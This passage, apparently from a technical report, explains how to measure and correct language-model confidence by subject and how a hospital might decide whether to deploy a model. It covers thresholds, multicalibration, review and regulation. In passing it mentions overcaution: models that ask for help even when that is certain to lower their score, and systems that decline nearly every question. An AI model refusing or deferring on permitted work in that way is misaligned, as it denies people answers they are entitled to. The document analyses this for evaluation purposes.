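Anthropic divides its honesty tests by type rather than by field. The honesty chapter of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, has sections on human feedback, factual questions, factual honesty in several languages, and false premises, but none devoted to medicine or law. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine model releases, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

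Artificial Analysis publishes scores by domain, but its coloured chart doesn't show self-knowledge separately. For now, a hospital or law firm that wants a table of self-knowledge by subject will almost certainly have to make one itself.

### The case for a single number

A headline score is worth keeping. Someone choosing between 30 models needs a ranking, which is hard to get from a table with eight subjects and four measures, because it has 32 figures for each model. A company could also advertise whichever of the 32 looked best. A fixed formula, such as AA-Omniscience's net score, is harder to manipulate.

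The stronger argument is that a table of noisy subject scores can mislead people more than a well-measured average. In the Atlas, a model's overall AUROC was far more reproducible than its profile across subjects. The reliability of a typical profile was about 0.27, so most of its variation is noise. If a model got only 20 pregnancy questions wrong, a tester might therefore predict its AUROC on that subject more accurately from its overall score than from its pregnancy score.

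But this is an argument for testing each subject properly, or for admitting that there are too few data. The overall score is precise because it combines many questions, but most of them may have nothing to do with pregnancy. Its narrow interval reflects uncertainty about the average and leaves out how far the score on pregnancy questions might differ from it. Anyone who uses the average to estimate that score should add this second uncertainty, which will make the interval much wider.

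A report can include both a headline score and a table of subjects. For a particular hospital, the best headline is usually the harm-weighted score, with weights fixed in advance so that nobody can choose them to flatter a model. The worst subject should appear next to it, with its interval and number of errors. People who publish a benchmark for general use can't know each reader's usage or harms, so an equal-weight average is a reasonable headline, provided the counts for every subject are also available. If a subject has too few errors to score, its row should show the counts and leave the score blank.

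## Correcting confidence and setting answer thresholds for each subject

Once testers have measured a model's confidence in each subject, they can use the results to help decide which questions it should answer. This requires an answer threshold, the confidence below which the system abstains or passes the question to a person. Answers given with 90% confidence are often more accurate in some subjects than in others, which keeps a threshold from working as intended.

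### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, abstaining is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p - c(1-p)$ points on average, which is better than abstaining when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, as in AA-Omniscience, the threshold is 50%. With $c = 9$, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones, so the threshold is 90%.

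The threshold can differ between subjects because errors can do more harm in some subjects than in others. The hospital in the earlier example counted an error about pregnancy as ten units of harm, one about dose adjustment as five and any other as one. If a right answer is worth one unit, the thresholds are 91%, 83% and 50%. Abstaining may also carry a penalty, since someone else then has to find the answer. If an error loses $c$ units and abstaining loses $d$, the threshold is $(c-d)/(1+c)$, so with $c = 9$ and $d = 1$ it falls from 90% to 80%.

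The $p$ in this rule is the real chance of being right, but the system only has the model's confidence, so a sound rule can lead to bad decisions in subjects where the two differ. Suppose the threshold is 90% and, in one subject, answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right only 60% of the time. A hundred such answers earn 60 points and lose 360, for a total of −300. Abstaining on all of them would have scored zero.

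### Why one correction can't repair every subject

The usual remedy is to correct the confidence after the model has answered, using a set of graded answers. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the stated confidence $s$ by a single number $T$:

$$\ln\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With $T = 2$, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a stated 90% becomes 75%. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits any curve that never falls as stated confidence rises.

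All three methods use only the stated confidence, so they correct two answers with the same stated confidence to the same value. In the drug-dosing example, every answer had a confidence of 80%, though accuracy was 84% in one subject and 44% in the other. The best single value for both is 80%, the overall accuracy, so even a perfect global correction would leave every answer at 80%.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar saw this when they applied temperature scaling and isotonic regression to 12 real models. Both methods improved overall calibration, but the results were less consistent in the hidden regions of over- and underconfidence, and calibration often got worse on questions where it had been good. A local correction based on their learned maps reduced the error in both kinds of region.

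Corrections of this type also don't improve discrimination. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a strictly increasing correction leaves AUROC unchanged. Applying these corrections separately to each subject can raise the pooled AUROC by reordering answers from different subjects, but it doesn't change the AUROC within any subject.

### Separate corrections need enough data

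An alternative is to fit a separate correction for each subject, but each correction is then based only on that subject's graded answers. Suppose a model's stated 90% confidence is accurate in one subject, and the tester has ten graded answers at that level. There is a 35% chance that all ten are correct, in which case the correction would raise 90% to 100%, and a 7% chance that seven or fewer are correct, in which case it would lower 90% to 70% or less. With eight subjects and ten confidence levels in each, there are 80 estimates where such errors can occur.

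A rough calculation shows when a correction is worth making. Let $a$ be the true accuracy at some confidence level and $\delta$ the gap between that accuracy and the stated confidence. Leaving the confidence alone gives a squared error of $\delta^2$. Replacing it with the accuracy observed on $n$ answers gives an expected squared error of $a(1-a)/n$. The correction therefore helps on average when

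$$n > \frac{a(1-a)}{\delta^2}$$

If a model is right 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence, three graded answers at that level are enough for a correction to improve its stated confidence on average, though three are too few for setting a threshold. If it is right 87% of the time, the correction needs about 126 answers. Small errors are often better left alone because correcting them takes so many graded answers.

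These answers must also be new, and their questions must be typical of the ones people will ask. If the set of answers is too small, the guarantee can be too weak to be meaningful in practice, according to *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021).

A compromise is to fit one correction to all the answers together and add a single shift for each subject. Average confidence then matches accuracy in every subject on the data used for fitting. Confidence may still differ from accuracy at particular levels, for instance if the model is underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 90%.

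### Multicalibration step by step

Multicalibration, by contrast, covers every confidence level in every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) as a protection against discrimination in predictions about people. The basic algorithm, in the version that Detommaso and colleagues describe, works like this:

1. Round every confidence to a fixed grid, such as tenths, so that many answers share each level.
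2. For each group and each level, find the gap $\Delta$, which is accuracy minus confidence among that group's answers at that level.
3. Multiply $\Delta^2$ by the share of all answers that fall in this slice. The product is the amount by which correcting the slice would lower the Brier score.
4. Add up the products for each group. If no group's total is above a chosen tolerance $\alpha$, stop.
5. Otherwise, take the slice with the largest product, add $\Delta$ to the confidence of every answer in it, round again, and go back to step 2.

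In a hypothetical set of 200 answers, each has a confidence of 0.8. Forty are about pregnancy and 40 are about high-alert medicines, including 20 that are about both.

| Answers | Number | Right | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy only | 20 | 12 (60%) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Both | 20 | 8 (40%) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| High-alert only | 20 | 16 (80%) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
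| Neither | 140 | 124 (89%) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

At the start, 20 of the 40 pregnancy answers are right, so the gap is −0.30 and the product is 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. For high-alert medicines, 24 of 40 are right, so the gap is −0.20 and the product is 0.008. Pregnancy has the larger product, so round 1 lowers the confidence for all 40 pregnancy answers to 0.5.

The high-alert group now has answers at two confidence levels. The 20 at 0.8 are right 80% of the time and need no change. The 20 at 0.5 are right 40% of the time, so round 2 lowers them to 0.4. But those 20 are also in the pregnancy group, and without them the pregnancy answers still at 0.5 are right 60% of the time. Round 3 raises these to 0.6, and both groups are then calibrated at every level.

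Correcting the two groups independently would have produced the wrong confidence values here. The pregnancy correction is −0.30 and the high-alert correction is −0.20, so confidence in an answer in both groups would have dropped from 0.8 to 0.3, although such answers are right 40% of the time. Confidence in high-alert answers unrelated to pregnancy would have dropped to 0.6, although 0.8 was correct.

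The three rounds lower the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.140. They also make the model underconfident overall, with an average confidence of 74% and an accuracy of 80%, because the 140 answers that belong to neither group keep a confidence of 80%. Adding a third group that contains every answer would prevent this underconfidence.

To use the result on new questions, the system has to store the list of corrections and apply them in order. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) notes that the original pseudocode omits this detail. For a new answer in both groups, the corrections would lower a confidence of 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.4. The system must also be able to identify a question's groups before it shows the answer.

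The algorithm always stops in fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds, but it overfits easily because the slices can become very small. Detommaso and colleagues made the slices larger by correcting all of a group's answers above or below a given level. They also rescaled the confidence in a slice instead of shifting it by a constant, and stopped the algorithm when the next slice was too small or when the Brier score on a separate set of answers no longer improved.

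### Results on language models

Detommaso and colleagues were the first to apply multicalibration to the confidence of language models. They tested four open models, all now old, on six sets of questions. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. They grouped questions either by clustering similar ones or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it involved mathematics.

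The basic algorithm had a worse Brier score than a simple global correction on all six sets. The improved version did better, but never beat a global rescaling by more than 0.005. The table gives the typical gap between confidence and accuracy for some MMLU topics, calculated as the square root of the published squared error.

| Topic | Uncorrected | Global rescaling | Improved multicalibration |
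|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 36 points | 10 points | 9 points |
| Medicine | 25 points | 8 points | 8 points |
| Mathematics | 40 points | 16 points | 15 points |
| Security | 39 points | 19 points | 15 points |
| Religion | 30 points | 26 points | 25 points |

Most of the improvement in law and medicine came from the global rescaling, which used no groups. These models' errors must have run mostly in the same direction across topics, which a global correction can fix. The comparison is slightly unfair to multicalibration because its groups came from the yes-or-no questions, not from the MMLU topics in the table. Using those topics as the groups might have improved the results more.

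Topics made a bigger difference in the October 2026 study by Fedorova and colleagues, who used the basic algorithm on Qwen3-8B. Their topics were clusters of similar questions. They then added ten groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, corrected itself or seriously considered two answers. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, assigned these groups from the reasoning. The table shows Brier scores on new questions.

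| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

The reasoning groups cut the Brier score by a further 4.5% to 15.0%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, also lowered the score on all four sets when used to read the reasoning, so the gain does not depend on a large model. Counting hedging words and measuring the length of the reasoning also helped, though less.

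However, reasoning groups did not narrow the gap in the worst topics. On PopQA, a set of factual questions of which Qwen3-8B got only 21% right, the typical gap in the worst topic was about 66 points after the global correction, 30 after the topic correction, and 31 with reasoning groups added. Some of the remaining gap is probably noise, because the smallest topics had only about 40 test questions. But 30 points is far too much for a topic where errors are dangerous, and the Brier score of 0.114 does not reveal it.

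### When a simpler correction is enough

Multicalibration is sometimes unnecessary. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on images, text and tables of data about people. On the tables, models that were well calibrated overall also tended to be well calibrated within each group, and multicalibration did not significantly improve simple neural networks.

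On images and text, multicalibration reduced the worst group's calibration error in five of six cases. Isotonic regression, which has no settings to tune, did so in four. For a model that detects toxic comments, the worst group's error was 0.060 before any correction, 0.043 after multicalibration and 0.032 after isotonic regression. For a model that rates product reviews, multicalibration cut the error from 0.094 to 0.047, while isotonic regression cut it only to 0.078.

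The largest model in the study had 90 million parameters, and all the tasks were yes-or-no predictions that the models had trained on directly. That training probably explains much of the good calibration within groups. A commercial chatbot hasn't been trained this way on a hospital's questions, so a tester shouldn't assume that good overall calibration extends to questions about pregnancy. It still makes sense to follow Hansen and colleagues' advice to try a simple global correction first, then check whether calibration is good enough in the worst group.

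They also warn that the original algorithm needs a lot of data. The number of answers required for its guarantee grows with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the allowed error takes 16 times as many answers. They left out groups smaller than 0.5% of the data. They found that the algorithms were very sensitive to their settings, and that many settings gave no improvement. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that algorithms of this kind still depend on rounding the predictions again at every step.

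A hospital with a few hundred graded answers per subject probably has enough data to fit, at most, one global correction plus a shift for each subject. It has to check whichever correction it chooses on questions it did not use for fitting.

### Borrowing a correction from another subject

A tester who lacks graded answers in one subject might reuse a correction from another. Afrin and Shihab tested this in September 2026, using models as judges. Each judge gave a probability that another model's answer was correct, so the study is about confidence in general, not self-knowledge. Across 13 judges and eight domains, including school mathematics, programming and summaries, they transferred corrections from one domain to another 1,176 times. The table covers the main set of 448 transfers, which used eight small open models.

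| Correction | Graded answers from | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | One other domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | The domain itself (16 answers) | −0.171 | 9% |

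A correction fitted on 16 graded answers from the target domain did better than Platt scaling fitted on 24 from another domain. Each domain had only 40 questions, so the harm rates are uncertain, with ranges of 18% to 48% for transferred Platt scaling and 0% to 24% for temperature scaling fitted on the target domain. The most flexible methods transferred worst, presumably because they fit their original domain more closely.

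Transferred Platt scaling did more harm to models whose confidence was already more accurate. With four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, it made the Brier score worse in 55% of cases. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only commercial model in the study, it worsened the score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 answers from the domain itself improved it by 0.052. The Claude result covers only one model and 56 transfers, but it fits the pattern, since confidence that is already fairly good is easier to make worse.

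Fedorova and colleagues found similar failures when Qwen3-8B rated its own answers. A global correction fitted on MMLU worked almost as well on MMLU-Pro as one fitted on MMLU-Pro itself, with Brier scores of 0.187 and 0.184. But a global correction fitted on PopQA worsened the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.439. The model got 21% of the PopQA questions right and 83% of the MMLU ones, so the correction lowered confidence in MMLU answers that were mostly right. Corrections based only on the written reasoning usually transferred better, but those fitted on PopQA still slightly worsened the score on MMLU.

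The difference in accuracy was a useful warning in that case, but Afrin and Shihab show that it isn't a reliable one. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 25% and the other half 75%. In one subject these figures are correct. In another they are reversed, so the 25% answers are right 75% of the time and the 75% answers are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in both subjects, yet a correction that suits the first is off by 50 points on every answer in the second. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new subject without either some graded answers from that subject or assumptions about how the subjects are related.

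A correction fitted on other subjects can also make a working threshold perform worse. When Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on all domains except the one being tested and kept the threshold at 50%, the share of answers above it fell from 74% to 37%. The decisions got worse by their measure of cost, even though such corrections had improved the Brier score on average.

### Shared and separate thresholds

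If nobody corrects the model's stated confidence, a single threshold can favour the subjects where the model is already good. Suppose a wrong answer loses nine points, the threshold is 90% stated confidence, and the model has 100 questions in each of two subjects.

| Stated confidence | Interactions | Pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 38 of 40 right | 46 of 50 right |
| 90% | 18 of 20 right | 18 of 30 right |
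| 70% | 28 of 40 right | 12 of 20 right |

With no threshold, accuracy is 84% for interactions and 76% for pregnancy. With the threshold, it is 93% and 80%, so the gap grows from 8 points to 13. The threshold removes 12 of the 16 errors about interactions but only 8 of the 24 about pregnancy, because the system gave most of its wrong pregnancy answers with high confidence. It also answers more questions about pregnancy (80) than about interactions (60), although it is less accurate on pregnancy.

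Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this effect in five datasets of images and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In a task that involved deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the model was right 65% of the time in its worst group and 77% in the next worst when it answered everything. When it answered only the half it was most confident about, these figures rose to 75% and 95%. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose, because the model's most confident answers for that group were the most likely to be wrong.

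Their explanation gives each right answer a score equal to its confidence and each wrong answer the negative of its confidence. If these scores have a symmetric distribution with a fairly ordinary shape, such as a bell curve, the effect of a higher threshold depends on whether the model is right more than half the time. If it is, most of the extreme scores are positive, and a higher threshold raises accuracy. If it isn't, most of them are negative and a higher threshold lowers accuracy, so a strict threshold isn't automatically safe in a subject the model mostly gets wrong.

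Jones and colleagues tested image classifiers and early language models on groups chosen because such models were known to fail there, so the effect may be milder between ordinary subjects. They reduced it by training models to be about equally accurate in every group. A hospital can't retrain a commercial model, but it can set a separate answer threshold for each subject.

In the example, raising the pregnancy threshold to 95% changes that subject's score from 64 − 144 = −80 points to 46 − 36 = +10. The system leaves 30 more pregnancy questions unanswered, so staff lose 18 right answers and avoid 12 wrong ones. This improves the score at a penalty of nine points per error, but would lower it if the penalty were less than 1.5 points. Raising the threshold to 95% in both subjects would prevent the same pregnancy errors, but the system would also decline 20 questions about interactions and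 lose another 18 right answers.

A separate threshold still needs a fair amount of data, but less than a full correction, because the tester only has to find the confidence level above which answers are accurate enough. With 46 of 50 answers right, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 81% to 97%, so the tester can't yet be confident that the pregnancy answers above the new threshold meet the 90% requirement. The tester should also expect slightly lower accuracy on the next set of questions, because they chose the threshold based on good results on this set.

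### When confidence is uninformative

No correction or threshold can help if confidence carries no information about which answers are right. An accurate correction would then give every answer in the subject the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy there. The system should answer every question in the subject if that accuracy is above $c/(1+c)$ and none if it is below.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on natural science and GPT-5.4's on formal reasoning, both from the Atlas, come close to this. With a nine-point penalty per error, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 164 right and seven wrong answers score 164 − 63 = 101 points, and answering everything is worthwhile until the penalty exceeds about 23 points. GPT-5.4 had 209 right answers and 41 wrong ones, so answering everything would score 209 − 369 = −160. GPT-5.4 should therefore decline every question if its confidence really is uninformative, even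 though it would have got 209 right.

Recovering some of those answers requires another signal. Agreement between repeated answers, or the signs of hesitation that Fedorova and colleagues found in written reasoning, might separate right answers from wrong ones where stated confidence does not. The tester would have to measure the new signal in that subject before setting a threshold on it.

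## Deciding whether to deploy a model in a specialised field

An answer threshold determines how each answer is handled. A hospital or law firm must also decide whether the model should answer questions on a subject at all, and whether a person should check its answers first. The hospital or firm needs to agree on how many errors it will accept before it sees the results, because people can justify almost any result once they have seen it.

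### Setting limits before the test

The most useful thing to limit is the rate of confident errors, meaning wrong answers that the user would see because their confidence reaches the subject's answer threshold. This rate is a share of all questions asked on the subject, including those the system passes to a person.

The limit should be stricter where errors do more harm. If $h_k$ is the harm from one error in subject $k$, and $H$ is the most harm the hospital will accept per 100 questions, the limit in errors per 100 questions is

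$$L_k = \frac{H}{h_k}$$

In the earlier example, an error about pregnancy counted as ten units of harm, one about dose adjustment as five and any other as one. If the hospital accepts five units per 100 questions, the limits on error rates are 0.5% for pregnancy, 1% for dose adjustment and 5% for everything else.

Choosing $H$ is a judgement, and regulators give little help with it. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the paper discusses acceptance criteria without explaining how to write the design requirements those criteria should come from. A sensible starting point for $H$ is the harm done by errors in the service that staff use now.

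The FDA paper is more useful for setting the weights $h_k$. It rates a function by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, summarises some of the paper's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. The law firm WSGR notes that the same output can carry different risks for a patient and a professional, or for a generalist and a specialist. A hospital that opens its assistant to patients should therefore set the weights again.

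The hospital should compare each limit with the upper confidence bound on the error rate, since the rate measured in a test can be low by chance. The bound used below is the true error rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 5% of the time.

A second, looser limit applies if a pharmacist checks every answer before anyone uses it. If reviewers catch a share $r$ of the model's errors, the limit becomes

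$$L_k^{\text{review}} = \frac{L_k}{1-r}$$

The hospital can measure $r$ by planting wrong answers among the ones its pharmacists check. If they catch 83 of 100, the lower bound on their catch rate is about 76%. The hospital can then fairly safely assume 75%, which makes each limit four times as high.

### A worked decision for five subjects

The hospital sets its thresholds, then tests the whole system on new questions. These results are invented.

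| Subject | Questions | Right answers shown | Confident errors | Upper bound | Limit alone | Limit with review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 600 | 500 | 15 (2.5%) | 3.8% | 5% | 20% | Answer |
| Adverse reactions | 600 | 480 | 24 (4.0%) | 5.6% | 5% | 20% | Answer with review |
| Pharmacogenetics | 50 | 35 | 0 | 5.8% | 5% | 20% | Answer with review |
| Dose adjustment | 600 | 430 | 12 (2.0%) | 3.2% | 1% | 4% | Answer with review |
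| Pregnancy | 600 | 420 | 18 (3.0%) | 4.4% | 0.5% | 2% | Block |

The model had a lower error rate on questions about pregnancy than on questions about adverse reactions. The hospital still blocks pregnancy questions because it counts each error on them as ten times as harmful.

Adverse reactions missed the first limit because the test can't rule out a true rate above 5%, even though the observed rate was 4.0%. At the same observed rate, it would take roughly 1,400 questions to bring the upper bound below the limit. The hospital should fix the size of that second test beforehand, because adding questions until the bound happened to fall below 5% would make the bound too optimistic.

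The model made no errors in pharmacogenetics, but 50 questions were too few for the subject to pass, while 59 without an error would have been enough. Each answer a pharmacist checks adds to the evidence, so a subject can start under review and move to less review later.

Some good models will also fail the strictest limits. With 600 pregnancy questions, a model can pass alone only if it makes no confident errors. A model with a true error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, would still fail 45% of the time. A test of 1,600 questions allows up to three errors, and the same model would pass 92% of the time.

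The decision on dose adjustment depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they caught only half, the limit with review would be 2% instead of 4%, and the hospital would have to block that subject too.

The assistant may save less work than the table suggests. If half of the hospital's questions concern interactions, as in the earlier example, pharmacists will still handle about 57% of all questions. That is every question on other subjects, plus the 14% of interaction questions on which the model's confidence fell below the threshold.

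### What to do with a subject that fails

The hospital has four main ways to deal with a failing subject, and it can combine them.

| Response | Works best when | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the scope | The system can recognise the subject's questions | How many slip through, and how many others it blocks |
| Use another model | Another model passes in that subject | That model, on new questions |
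| Add retrieval | The errors come from missing or outdated facts | The complete system, including questions its sources can't answer |
| Pass questions to a specialist | Someone qualified can reply in time | The number of questions and the wait |

Narrowing the scope requires a filter. Suppose staff ask 10,000 questions a year, 600 of them about pregnancy, and the filter recognises 95% of those. The other 30 still reach the model, and at the tested rate of 3% they would produce about one confident error a year. If the filter also wrongly flags 2% of the questions on other subjects, it blocks 188 of them. The 30 pregnancy questions it misses may also be harder than average. A question about isotretinoin for acne in a woman of 25 concerns pregnancy even if it doesn't mention it, because the drug causes severe birth defects. Conversations can also drift from an allowed subject into a blocked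 one, which Innolitics lists among the failures that the FDA proposes to test for.

Another model may do better in the failing subject. If the hospital tests six models on the same pregnancy questions and picks the one with the highest score, luck will have helped that model, so the hospital needs new questions to find out how good it is. Using a second model also means the hospital has to retest both from then on.

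Passing questions to a specialist works only if the right questions get passed on. A model told to ask for help when it is unsure may ask too often, which is a less familiar problem than asking too rarely. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models ask for help even when doing so is certain to lower their score. If the hospital instead uses a threshold fitted on graded answers, it at least knows roughly how many questions its specialists will receive.

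### Whether models search when they need to

Retrieval, which finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers, is an obvious remedy for errors about rare or outdated facts. But in many products the model has to trigger the search, and it may not do so when its confidence in its own answer is too high.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial products on 400 multiple-choice questions. Half asked for widely known facts, and half asked about details from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, which, as far as the researchers knew, was after the models' training data ended. Each product could use its own web search, and every question included an option to say there was not enough information.

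GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did well, searching on 90–92% of the news questions but only 2 of the 200 familiar ones, and answering 83% of the news questions correctly. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. Of the other 152, it abstained on 90 and answered the rest without searching. In most of those cases, it seems to have detected that it lacked the fact but still did not use the search tool that would have supplied it. The researchers could not reliably tell when the remaining two products had searched.

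The models did well partly because the wording of some questions hinted that a search was needed. About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", while only one of the familiar questions did. On a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching when it is needed, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83–0.85 on questions with a cue and 0.57–0.58 on those without. A question about a drug dose in kidney failure usually has no such cue.

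The study ran each question once, on models that are now old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current products. It also didn't test outdated knowledge, which should worry a hospital most. The models had never seen the news they were asked about, but a model that learned an old guideline can answer from memory and may not search. A tester can check this by asking about guidelines that have changed since the model's training and counting how often it searches.

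The simplest fix is to make the system search on every question in a risky subject, but then the quality of the sources matters a great deal. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared several document collections and found that models searched far more when the collection was poor. Its measure of search overhead was 3.6 times as high, on average, with a noisy collection of web pages as with up-to-date Wikipedia. The noisy collection also gave the second-best results for abstaining correctly, perhaps because consistently useless documents make it clear that no answer is available. The paper raises the possibility that models respond to an unanswerable question as if it only needed more searching. That would be a problem in drug information, where some questions lack adequate evidence, as the Swedish service found.

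Searching first doesn't remove errors either, as the 2024 tests of legal research tools showed.

Lin and colleagues measured the confidence of four models working as agents on tasks of up to 50 steps. Pooling all the stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. A hospital whose assistant searches several times before answering should therefore report confident errors separately for short and long searches, and it can't assume that a threshold fitted without search still holds.

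### How far to rely on human reviewers

In the worked example, three of the five subjects depend on a pharmacist noticing when the model is wrong, and there is some reason to worry that the pharmacist won't. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports that AI advice cut this willingness from 44% to 3%. The paper covers five experiments with 3,132 participants in total.

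Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline. The researchers chose details that the AI model almost always got wrong, so that relying on it could not be a sensible way to save effort. The drop in the rate of declining, from 44% to 3%, comes from one experiment with 310 people, in which anyone who asked for advice received one of three prepared wrong answers. News reports such as *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) present it alongside a rise in confidence from 30% to 76%, which comes from a different experiment. In that second experiment, only 17% declined without AI advice and 1% with it, and the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%.

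Financial incentives helped a little. When people earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question, they declined to answer 8% of the time with AI advice available, up from 2% without the incentives. Without the advice, they declined 41% of the time. The last experiment is the closest to a pharmacist's review because the advice appeared automatically. With money at stake, the rate of declining was 39% without advice and 7% with it.

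The participants were not experts answering questions in their own field, so a hospital can't use the results to estimate how many errors its pharmacists will miss. Pharmacists know more about drugs than most people know about film costumes, and they can look things up. But they will also have seen the model be right hundreds of times, so they will have more reason to trust it than the participants did.

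The hospital therefore needs to measure its own catch rate, using the planted errors. These should be errors the model made confidently in the test, because absurd ones are too easy to spot. Every reviewed subject should include some, because a catch rate of 83% on drug interactions may not hold for dose calculations. The hospital should also keep planting errors after release, in case reviewers become less careful.

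Having the pharmacist write down an answer before seeing the model's may also help, though none of the five experiments tried this. Doing it for every question would take up most of the time the model saves, but doing it for a sample would show how often the model's answer changes a pharmacist's mind, and in which direction. Reviewers also need a way to record that they can't confirm an answer, and if they never use it, they are probably approving too many answers.

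### When blocking does more harm than answering

An acceptance limit is based only on the harm from wrong answers, not the benefit of right ones. In the pregnancy test, the model would have shown 420 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses ten, the model scores 420 − 180 = 240 points, compared with zero for showing nothing. By this reasoning, which is also used to set answer thresholds, the hospital should let the model answer.

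Which rule is better depends on where the blocked questions go. Of the 438 answers shown, 95.9% were right. If another source answers every blocked question, blocking reduces errors only when that source is right more than 95.9% of the time. A specialist drug-information service may well be that accurate, but a junior doctor relying on memory at night may not be. If the doctor were right 90% of the time, the same 438 questions would produce about 44 errors instead of 18. Even at the upper bound of 4.4%, the model would have made about 26.

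This favours the model too much in one respect. A doctor who is unsure and has no assistant may wait until morning or choose a safer drug, and the film experiments suggest that a confident answer on the screen makes such caution less likely. Still, the limits in the worked example make sense only because a specialist can take the blocked questions. A clinic without a specialist should measure how accurately its staff answer the same questions and base its limits on the results.

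The same concern also comes up in the debate over the FDA's discussion paper. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly set rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules because it represents device makers and AI developers, among others, but the FDA also takes the concern seriously in its paper. According to Innolitics, the paper would count refusing too much as a failure and treats sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm. WSGR reports that the FDA also asks whether to compare some devices with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a long wait or no care.

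A deployment plan should set a minimum rate of correct answers as well as a maximum error rate, because a model could meet every error limit by declining nearly every question. For example, a hospital might require the system to answer at least 60% of questions correctly in any subject where it is used.

### Groups of people and subjects of knowledge

Regulators have asked for results by subgroup for some time, mostly for groups of people. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that a device's labelling give performance estimates with confidence intervals and explain performance across important subgroups. It suggests grouping results by patient characteristics such as sex, age, race and disease severity, and by the sites and equipment that produced the data. It also recommends results for each operating point, which for a model that abstains would mean each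 answer threshold.

A device could meet all of this and still fail in one subject. Suppose an assistant makes confident errors on 3% of questions about men and 3% of questions about women, and all of the errors concern drug interactions. The results by sex would look even. A model can also be equally sound in every subject but misunderstand patients who write in a dialect. Pregnancy is both a group of patients and a subject, so a failure there would probably show up under either heading, whereas a failure in pharmacogenetics or inheritance tax would show up only in results by subject.

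The 2026 discussion paper comes closer to covering individual subjects. Innolitics lists ten test elements that the paper proposes. One is calibration, and false confidence about contested or outdated information counts as a safety failure. Another covers clinical knowledge, including interactions, contraindications and special populations. A third covers subgroup performance across demographics, dialects, accents and literacy. The list does not include calibration within each clinical topic, so a company could apparently still report one calibration figure for the whole device. The paper does propose testing the finished product as people will use it, rather than only the underlying model.

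None of this is binding yet, because the 2025 guidance is a draft and the discussion paper isn't guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finishing the 2025 guidance and drafting guidance on generative AI. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, so the eventual guidance could look quite different. The FDA regulates medical devices, not AI in general, so a hospital needs legal advice on whether its assistant is a medical device.

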